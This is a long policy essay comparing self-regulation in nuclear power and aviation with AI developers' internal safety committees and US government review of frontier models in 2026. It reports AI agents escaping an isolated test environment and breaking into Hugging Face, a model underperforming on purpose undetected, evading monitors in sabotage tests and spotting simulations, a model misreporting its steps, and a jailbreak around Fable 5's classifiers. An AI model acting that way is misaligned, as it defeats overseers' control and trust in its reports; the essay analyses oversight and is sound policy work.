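INPO's supporters present it as a supplement to the NRC. INPO told the Senate that its work was "fully complementary" to the NRC's oversight, and in slides for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, its former chief executive James Ellis called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the NRC checks that a plant complies with federal rules, INPO encourages it to do better than the rules require, and the plant's owner remains responsible for operating it safely.

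The best evidence that the public layer adds something is what its inspectors find. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, testimony given to Congress in 2006, reports that they had made more than 4,000 findings since 2001. About 97% were of low safety significance, which leaves roughly 120 that mattered more. Some of these faults had presumably got past the company's committees and INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, opposed a plan to replace some of the NRC's engineering inspections with the plants' own assessments, arguing that the inspections uncover hidden faults that the rest of the NRC's routine programme seldom reveals.

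The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a critic of the NRC, acknowledges that the agency's interventions restored a good safety culture at several plants before unresolved problems got out of control. But the group also thinks that the NRC's own staff work in a climate as bad as the one at those plants before it intervened, or worse. If so, a regulator can improve a company's safety culture even when its own is poor.

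*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving in to the industry. As evidence, it reported that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any improvements. That proportion is worrying but ambiguous, because an agency might close an issue after finding it less dangerous than it had seemed.

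All three layers can miss the same fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held, so nobody was hurt. NRC staff had suspected cracks in such lids and had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001. The company wanted to keep the plant running, and the NRC let it do so until February 2002. The plant's internal reviewers had not shut it down either.

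### The cases that nobody investigates

Investigators wrote most of these reports because something had gone wrong. Congress does not hold hearings on the good decisions a safety committee makes on an ordinary day. If the lining at Davis-Besse had been a little stronger or the leak a little slower, the plant might never have become a famous case.

The House report on the 737 MAX, which is more than 200 pages long, spends one paragraph on a decision by Boeing to stop flying the plane. In May 2017, less than a week before the first delivery, Boeing halted all flights of the 21 aircraft it had built because a supplier might have provided defective engine parts. It sent about 30 engines back for inspection. Boeing did this under the same commercial pressure it faced when it handled MCAS.

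Delegation also has a better overall record than the two MAX crashes suggest. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the same report. Over the previous 20 years, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95%. This kind of delegation was therefore in place during aviation's safest years, but that does not prove it is safe, because better pilot training, engines and air traffic control may explain much of the improvement.

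To compare two arrangements fairly, a researcher needs to know how many decisions were made under each. Suppose company committees made 10,000 decisions and caused ten disasters, while a regulator made 1,000 decisions and caused five. The committees would account for twice as many case histories, but the regulator's failure rate per decision would be five times as high. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if the decisions were equally difficult.

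## The record of AI developers' own safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-known internal safety body at an AI developer, but its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't count its good and bad decisions. The public record is mainly an interview with its chair, documents about how the company makes decisions, and the events of July to September 2026, when OpenAI repeatedly stopped some of its own work and called off a launch.

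### A committee that does not discuss its decisions

OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, when it had just begun training a new frontier model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, led the committee with three other directors, and the committee made recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. The company's chief scientist and head of security were also members, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* reported. Altman therefore helped review his own company's safety decisions and advise a board on which he sat.

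Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in 2024. By late 2025 the committee had four members, and all but its chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. In October 2025 Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, reported that four of the board's eight directors might not qualify as independent. One was Altman, and the other three ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to benefit from its sales. The board considered those three independent, and the attorneys general's conditions left that judgment to the board.

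In an Associated Press interview published by The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He also thought the attorneys general had largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their conditions used a stronger word than "request", letting the committee "require" safety measures, though Kolter may not have intended the distinction.

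The committee's exact powers are hard to establish. The conditions keep them consistent with earlier practice, which a September 2024 board document apparently describes. OpenAI had not published that document when a group of former employees and legal advocates asked for it in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group doubted that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff. It also noted that OpenAI's nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make the committee favour speed.

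The group's most useful proposal was that the attorneys general require the committee to record each important decision in writing at the time it is made. The attorneys general cannot simply overrule the committee, but in principle they could go to court if it let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, and they would then need evidence of those reasons. They may already know more than the public, because OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with their offices every quarter.

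### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They did this to meet a goal of the test, according to *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, a Reuters report published by Business Standard. The harm came from internal use, so a committee that voted only on releases would not have reviewed the test.

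The intrusion surprised OpenAI's officials. Business Standard adds that the company often ran several fast evaluations at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier training runs and internal deployments. The company acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

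OpenAI later tested the safeguards then used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If that is right, the models were under weaker control in OpenAI's own laboratory than they would have been in use by customers. A law that covers only release could make this worse, because it would give developers a legal reason to spend their safety budgets on the public version.

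The committee probably had the authority to prevent this, because it oversees development as well as release. Before July, it could have asked which tests ran without monitoring and insisted on better isolation for them. There is no public sign that it did either, though Kolter had mentioned a related danger in his interview, that an agent might read malicious text on the internet and accidentally leak data. Once the test was running, the committee could not have ordered staff to stop an attack they had not noticed.

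OpenAI has since given the power to stop such work to people who can act within minutes. Automated monitors now check for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert points to a serious breach, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

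Four directors with other jobs could not convene that quickly, so a committee has to oversee internal use differently. It could approve the rule, read the log of alerts and ask why staff had let a suspicious run continue. It could also protect the monitoring budget, which managers in a hurry might be tempted to cut. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being watched.

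Anthropic had this problem too. In July it disclosed that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused several kinds of work after the break-in, and some of the pauses in the table overlapped. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well.

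| When (2026) | What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the break-in | Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Until each kind of work met new controls |
| Between the break-in and August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| From August 7 | Internal work with a new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules | Until the work met the rules |
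| Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks |
| Late September | Training of its newest models | Until it had added safeguards |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced |

OpenAI writes that these decisions came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gives no figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for secure environments in mid-August. Business Standard called the slowdown unusual for a company that had greatly sped up its vetting of new models over the previous few years.

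The pauses differ in how much they show about OpenAI's judgment. The first ones followed a break-in that publicly embarrassed the company. The late September pause came as OpenAI disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* described it as the second halt in three months. Almost any company would stop and check its equipment after accidents like these, and a regulator would probably have ordered it to.

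The restriction of August 7 is better evidence that a developer can act on its own judgment before harm occurs. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff had tested it over the previous few days and concluded the night before that they could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's policy. The next day the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. A government office would be very unlikely to receive test results, form an opinion and issue an order overnight.

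But nothing in this record shows that the committee was involved. OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 attribute the decisions to "we", and none mentions the committee, which may have insisted on every pause or heard about them afterwards.

### How GPT-6 Astra was cleared for release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it first suspected the model was dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, assigns a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. Top management then decides whether to approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's committee "provides oversight" of these decisions.

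This matches OpenAI's account of the launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's tests, explains that an internal report on safeguards informed the advisory group's recommendation. Management then determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

The tests are a good argument for relying on the developer's expertise. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a well-protected web browser to attack and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the specialists found that the test version lacked some of the browser's usual protections. They asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

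An outside company, Irregular, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of the 226 problems in one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower danger level. It chose Critical instead, and its own policy then required it to add safeguards. The rating was probably not meant as advertising. Calling a model "too dangerous for ordinary rules" can be good advertising, but few companies would choose to advertise this way weeks after their own agents had hacked another firm.

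The decision to release was more debatable than the classification. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it produces before it answers. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in those notes. It succeeded when testers told it to underperform on purpose without being detected, and it evaded OpenAI's monitors in some sabotage tests. OpenAI considered this risk acceptable for now, mainly because these failures occurred when testers had told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in other tests.

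One of those other tests copied the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of the runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that such a result does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in real use could be better or worse.

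A careful committee could have voted either way on this evidence. If OpenAI's committee did weigh it, an explanation of how it balanced weaker monitoring against better test behaviour would show more about its independence than any description of its powers. OpenAI could publish that explanation and leave out technical details that might help an attacker.

OpenAI now requires staff to complete an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before they can use a model in the Astra class for the company's work, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The model then goes through a period of restricted use before most employees get it as a coding agent. This check can block a model at the stage where the July break-in happened, but OpenAI created the check and can remove it.

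### The release that OpenAI called off

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The model was more persistent than earlier versions when a task became difficult, which customers want, but it was more likely to go beyond its instructions. Mother Jones reported that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. Jain's public explanation, as CBS News reported it, did not include a score or a pass mark, so outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short.

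In the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. This suggests that employees who test models can change a launch plan. The accounts do not mention the board's committee.

The decision also hurt OpenAI, which announced it a day before its annual developer conference. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson gives the company credit for the decision and doubts that it was a publicity trick, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. He still finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was left to OpenAI. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its own agents, and a competitor with the same test results might have released the model.

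GPT-6.1 Astra was also a relatively easy model to hold back. A business that uses an agent to update its accounts doesn't want one that changes files it was told to leave alone and then gives a false report. If OpenAI had released the model, it would have lost customers and perhaps faced lawsuits, so its interests and the public's were much the same. Chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme had a similar reason to prevent explosions in their own plants.

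A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe for everybody else. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 came closer to this, since the company presumably gave up sales to keep a powerful model away from attackers. But the restriction only limited access, and management could decide on it without a committee overruling them.

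Some officials were unwilling to rely on OpenAI's restraint. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who was already suing the company, asked a court to stop it from developing new products unless a third party approved its safety standards.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and the other developers

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before the public used them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. The public learned of this only in June 2024, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it.

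The test was small and apparently did no serious harm, but nothing in the release process enforced the rule requiring the board's approval. Without such enforcement, a committee's veto depends on the launch team remembering, or choosing, to ask for approval. A developer could fix this by setting up its servers so that a new model cannot go live until the reviewers have entered their approval. A regulator could then check the record of approvals against the list of models in use.

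Anthropic's independent body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It influences the company through the directors it appoints, so its effect on any particular model is even harder to see than that of a committee that reviews releases.

Anthropic also changed its written commitments in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when several companies are racing closely, which is also when each has the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic made the change before Trust appointees gained a majority on its board in April, so this does not show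 whether a board they controlled would have kept the pledge. It also does not show whether the appointees who were already directors agreed with the argument or objected and lost.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety policies. These describe what each company intends to do when a model becomes dangerous, but they are little help in judging whether anyone inside the companies has ever stopped a launch that management wanted.

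### When management and the committee agree

OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can restrain itself at real cost, even while its competitors keep working. They refute the claim that a company will always release a model it can make money from. This supports the argument for management-based regulation, because a law that makes companies examine their own models will sometimes change what they do.

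The record gives much less support to the argument for a mandatory committee. A veto matters when management wants to release a model and the committee doesn't, and no such disagreement at a frontier developer is publicly known. OpenAI's management appears to have accepted every pause in the table, and the company might have done the same without a committee.

A safety committee can change what a company does without ever publicly vetoing a model. If management knows that the committee will refuse any model that fails a certain test, management will fix or drop a failing model before asking for a vote. A committee that approves every model will also have no vetoes, so outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of committee apart by counting vetoes.

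To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what happened before the vote, including whether the committee saw the test results two weeks before the launch or the evening before. The outsider would also need to know how often the committee asked for more tests or stronger safeguards, whether the company complied, whether management ever rejected the advisory group's recommendation, and how the committee responded if so. The company could answer most of these questions with dates and counts, without exposing a software flaw or a trade secret.

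There are good reasons to keep some of a committee's discussions private. Directors may speak more frankly if competitors and lawyers can't immediately read what they said, and a careless disclosure could show attackers where a model is vulnerable. But bank supervisors read risk committees' minutes in private, and local biosafety committees now have to publish theirs. A law could give a regulator the full record of an AI safety committee at once and the public a shorter version later. At least the regulator would then know whether Kolter's committee at OpenAI had ever stopped a model, which he has refused to say.

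## The record of government review of AI models

The US government has overruled a frontier AI developer, though no developer's safety committee is publicly known to have overruled management. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that made government testing of new models voluntary. Later that month the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 stayed offline for about 18 days. The White House then asked OpenAI to hold back the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

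### Four days on the market

In May, several large technology companies agreed to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, access to new models before release but no power to block them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Trump's order of June 2 built on this arrangement. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the order came weeks late because officials disagreed about how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be.

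Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public, so Anthropic added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company also maintains that the government explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality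 clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026).

Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. By Friday morning, at least five more companies had contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

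On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had seen no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a national security threat. At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei to say that export controls were coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

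The order barred access only for foreign nationals, but that included those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick back that night and said the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

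The government went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide withdrawal in little more than a day. That is strong evidence against the claim that public officials are always too slow for AI. But they were fast partly because they skipped some of the steps that normally slow a public decision, such as publishing reasons and holding a hearing on the evidence.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought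 defenders use the technique and called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

If they are right, the stop order was a mistake, because attackers could already do the same things with other models. But this account comes from Anthropic and an expert it had asked for help. The US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the government published neither the results nor its reasons. Its letter to Anthropic contained no details of the danger, and as of June 12 the company had received only verbal evidence.

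There is also a better argument for the order than the report provides. Only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary users from the hacking abilities of Mythos, so a small gap in them could have been a sign of a larger one. Officials who learned of the gap on Thursday couldn't know by Friday how far the problem extended. That would justify a short suspension while they found out, but it is harder to justify 18 days once testers had examined the technique.

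Anthropic thinks that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and many security experts agree. A rule that any bypass is grounds for withdrawal would therefore stop every frontier model. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools
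- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. An agreed scale like this would have given both sides something to discuss besides Amodei's attitude. But the companies it applied to would largely write it, so a public body would need to check where they had set the levels.

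### Treating a conversation as an export

The Commerce Department used an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security, a legal journal. The department doesn't have to consult the public before sending one, and it didn't publish the letter to Anthropic, which became public when Bloomberg obtained it.

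*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, examines the legal basis for Commerce's letter. Commerce cited a rule against helping military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreigners from every country and didn't specify which military use Commerce had in mind. Commerce also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

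The main legal difficulty is whether Anthropic exported anything. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law can treat this as a *deemed export* to the foreigner's home country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

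Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. The essay still calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". An article in Lawfare finds at least a plausible legal framework, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

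On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the main question. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It was losing sales every day, and persuading Lutnick was quicker than persuading a judge. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't necessarily have changed this, because a developer under a provisional order could also wait weeks to reach a court, though it would at least have seen the evidence.

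### How the restrictions on Anthropic ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The first talks ended two days later without an agreement. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. At least five departments and agencies took part in the technical discussions.

According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, rejected its first changes as inadequate, and the company made more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts programmers' harmless requests more often.

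The controls ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to his letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30, after various agency heads had approved the changes, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

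The government got a repaired classifier, and Anthropic also promised earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic negotiated these promises after it had lost access to its best product. A regulator working from a published rule would have had to say which of them the law required.

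The best evidence that government testing helped is the rejection of the first changes, which apparently led the company to improve a safeguard. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its tests.

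### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners. The government issued no formal order. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On Wednesday, June 24, Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

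The limited release began on June 26. The Information reported that Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer". CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the full launch on July 7 and released the model widely on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

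The two-week review was short compared with the months a drug company waits for approval, and OpenAI's selected customers could use the model in the meantime. It isn't clear how the review benefited the public. Officials didn't identify any specific fault in GPT-5.6 or any fix they had required. They may have found that the safeguards were already good enough, which would be useful to know, but no published test results show this.

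OpenAI also had nothing to appeal, because it had received only a request, which gave it no legal basis for a challenge. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had cited laws that a judge could interpret. Two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI could object only by launching anyway, without knowing how the government would respond.

### Voluntary testing or licensing?

A White House official objected when reporters described the end of the GPT-5.6 limits as a green light, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that Trump's June order bars mandatory licensing. The last claim overstates the order, which says only that its own provisions do not authorise licensing. The order left export-control law unchanged, and Commerce used that law ten days later.

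Lutnick had also described events differently. In a post quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests that the model needed approval.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. It says the government has decided what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it. It also says the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten any company that considers refusing. The Center, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly fears the secrecy, because officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before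 an election and leave out the Democratic one without anyone outside knowing. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to a court.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies rather than models and once worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, reached the same conclusion from the political right. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written shortly before he joined OpenAI, he calls the system an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. He thinks the danger is real and requires action, but he expected officials to refuse every broad release until they had a safety standard, because they could never feel comfortable approving a release without one.

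Events have only partly supported him. Officials allowed both models to be released within three weeks, without a public standard, so the lack of criteria didn't lead to endless refusals. But without criteria, the next developer could learn very little from the approval of Fable 5 about what its own model would have to pass.

Ball's point about cost is stronger. A developer earns back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension takes up about 15% of it. He also argues that developers need ordinary users to show them where safeguards fail or block too much, and a limited preview includes fewer of them.

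Other critics would object even if the criteria were clearer. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, opposes pre-approval in principle. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes export controls as a tool that works only when there is something physical to track, which is not the case for an online model. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals ignore export rules and that he had used a weaker Claude model to write working ransomware. These are good reasons to doubt that stopping one American model prevents much crime. They are weaker when nobody else can yet match the model's abilities, because even a few weeks' delay could give defenders time to repair their software.

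The word "licensing" is almost literally correct for Fable, since Commerce required a licence to serve foreign customers. It fits GPT-5.6 only if OpenAI could not safely have refused. The only company known to have refused received an order the same day, which suggests that OpenAI could not. But OpenAI had been cooperating on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and it might have accepted a short delay without the threat of an order.

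### Was it personal?

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using them and labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Sacks had called the company "woke". After the June order, one official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic another chance and now felt that "they screwed us". Officials who felt this way are unlikely to have weighed only the technical evidence.

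Sacks denied that the order was related to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Security officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of 111 that the administration had approved to receive Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked, but the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

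The treatment of OpenAI suggests that the model's abilities mattered as well, because Altman was on better terms with Trump and OpenAI's model was still delayed. But OpenAI kept a preview running and had weeks to talk to officials, while Anthropic had hours. Some of that difference came from timing, since Fable was already on the market. It is impossible to say how much came from dislike because the government hasn't published its reasons, which also makes it hard for officials to defend themselves against the suspicion.

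Industry influence is just as hard to trace. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from the withdrawal. The other companies that raised the alarm have not all been named, and some may have been competitors.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing in early August. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration presented a draft to a group of leading AI companies at the White House on August 4 and had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted edits in late July, though an official insisted that many more companies were involved.

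Smaller developers were unhappy about this (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Their complaint is reasonable. Regulators often ask an industry to comment on draft rules, but normally everyone can read the draft and see who wanted which change. A start-up can't prepare for a test it doesn't know, and the three companies that had helped edit this standard had the most to gain from a convenient one.

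Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable" approach, asking for an unclassified answer within 30 days and arguing that a rigorous process would need a law (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Schiff, one of the five, followed with the MONITOR Act in December.

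Meanwhile, the administration shifted its emphasis to the companies' own controls. Crowell & Moring describe the White House Accord of September 29 as a step in the opposite direction from the June order. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks due in 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The December meeting with the Accord's signatories produced no public criteria for the government's review. At the end of 2026, a developer with a new model therefore still didn't know when a government request might become an order.

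### Who tests the models, and with what money

CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, at roughly $80 million. Anthropic recently raised $65 billion in a single funding round, 6,500 times CAISI's annual budget.

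The comparison exaggerates the gap in safety expertise, because developers spend most of their money on things other than safety tests. Staffing is a better measure, and it also favors developers. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved enough people from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Ball adds that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared.

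The government also knows more about hacking than CAISI's budget suggests, because the NSA, which has far more experience of real attacks, took part in the Fable review. In other fields the testers may depend more on the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to explain their models, and Anthropic has offered the government "a significant compute allocation" for its tests. Such help is a practical way to make up for a small budget, but a tester that relies on a company's staff and computers will find it awkward to fail that company's model. Congress could remove the problem quite cheaply by paying for the computers itself.

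CAISI's independence from politicians weakened too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope the connection will bring the center more money and attention. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if its findings changed.

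The British institute has more money and is not involved in Washington's disputes. It has kept publishing findings, including those in September on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. But it has no power over an American release, and companies can leave a voluntary arrangement if they dislike the results.

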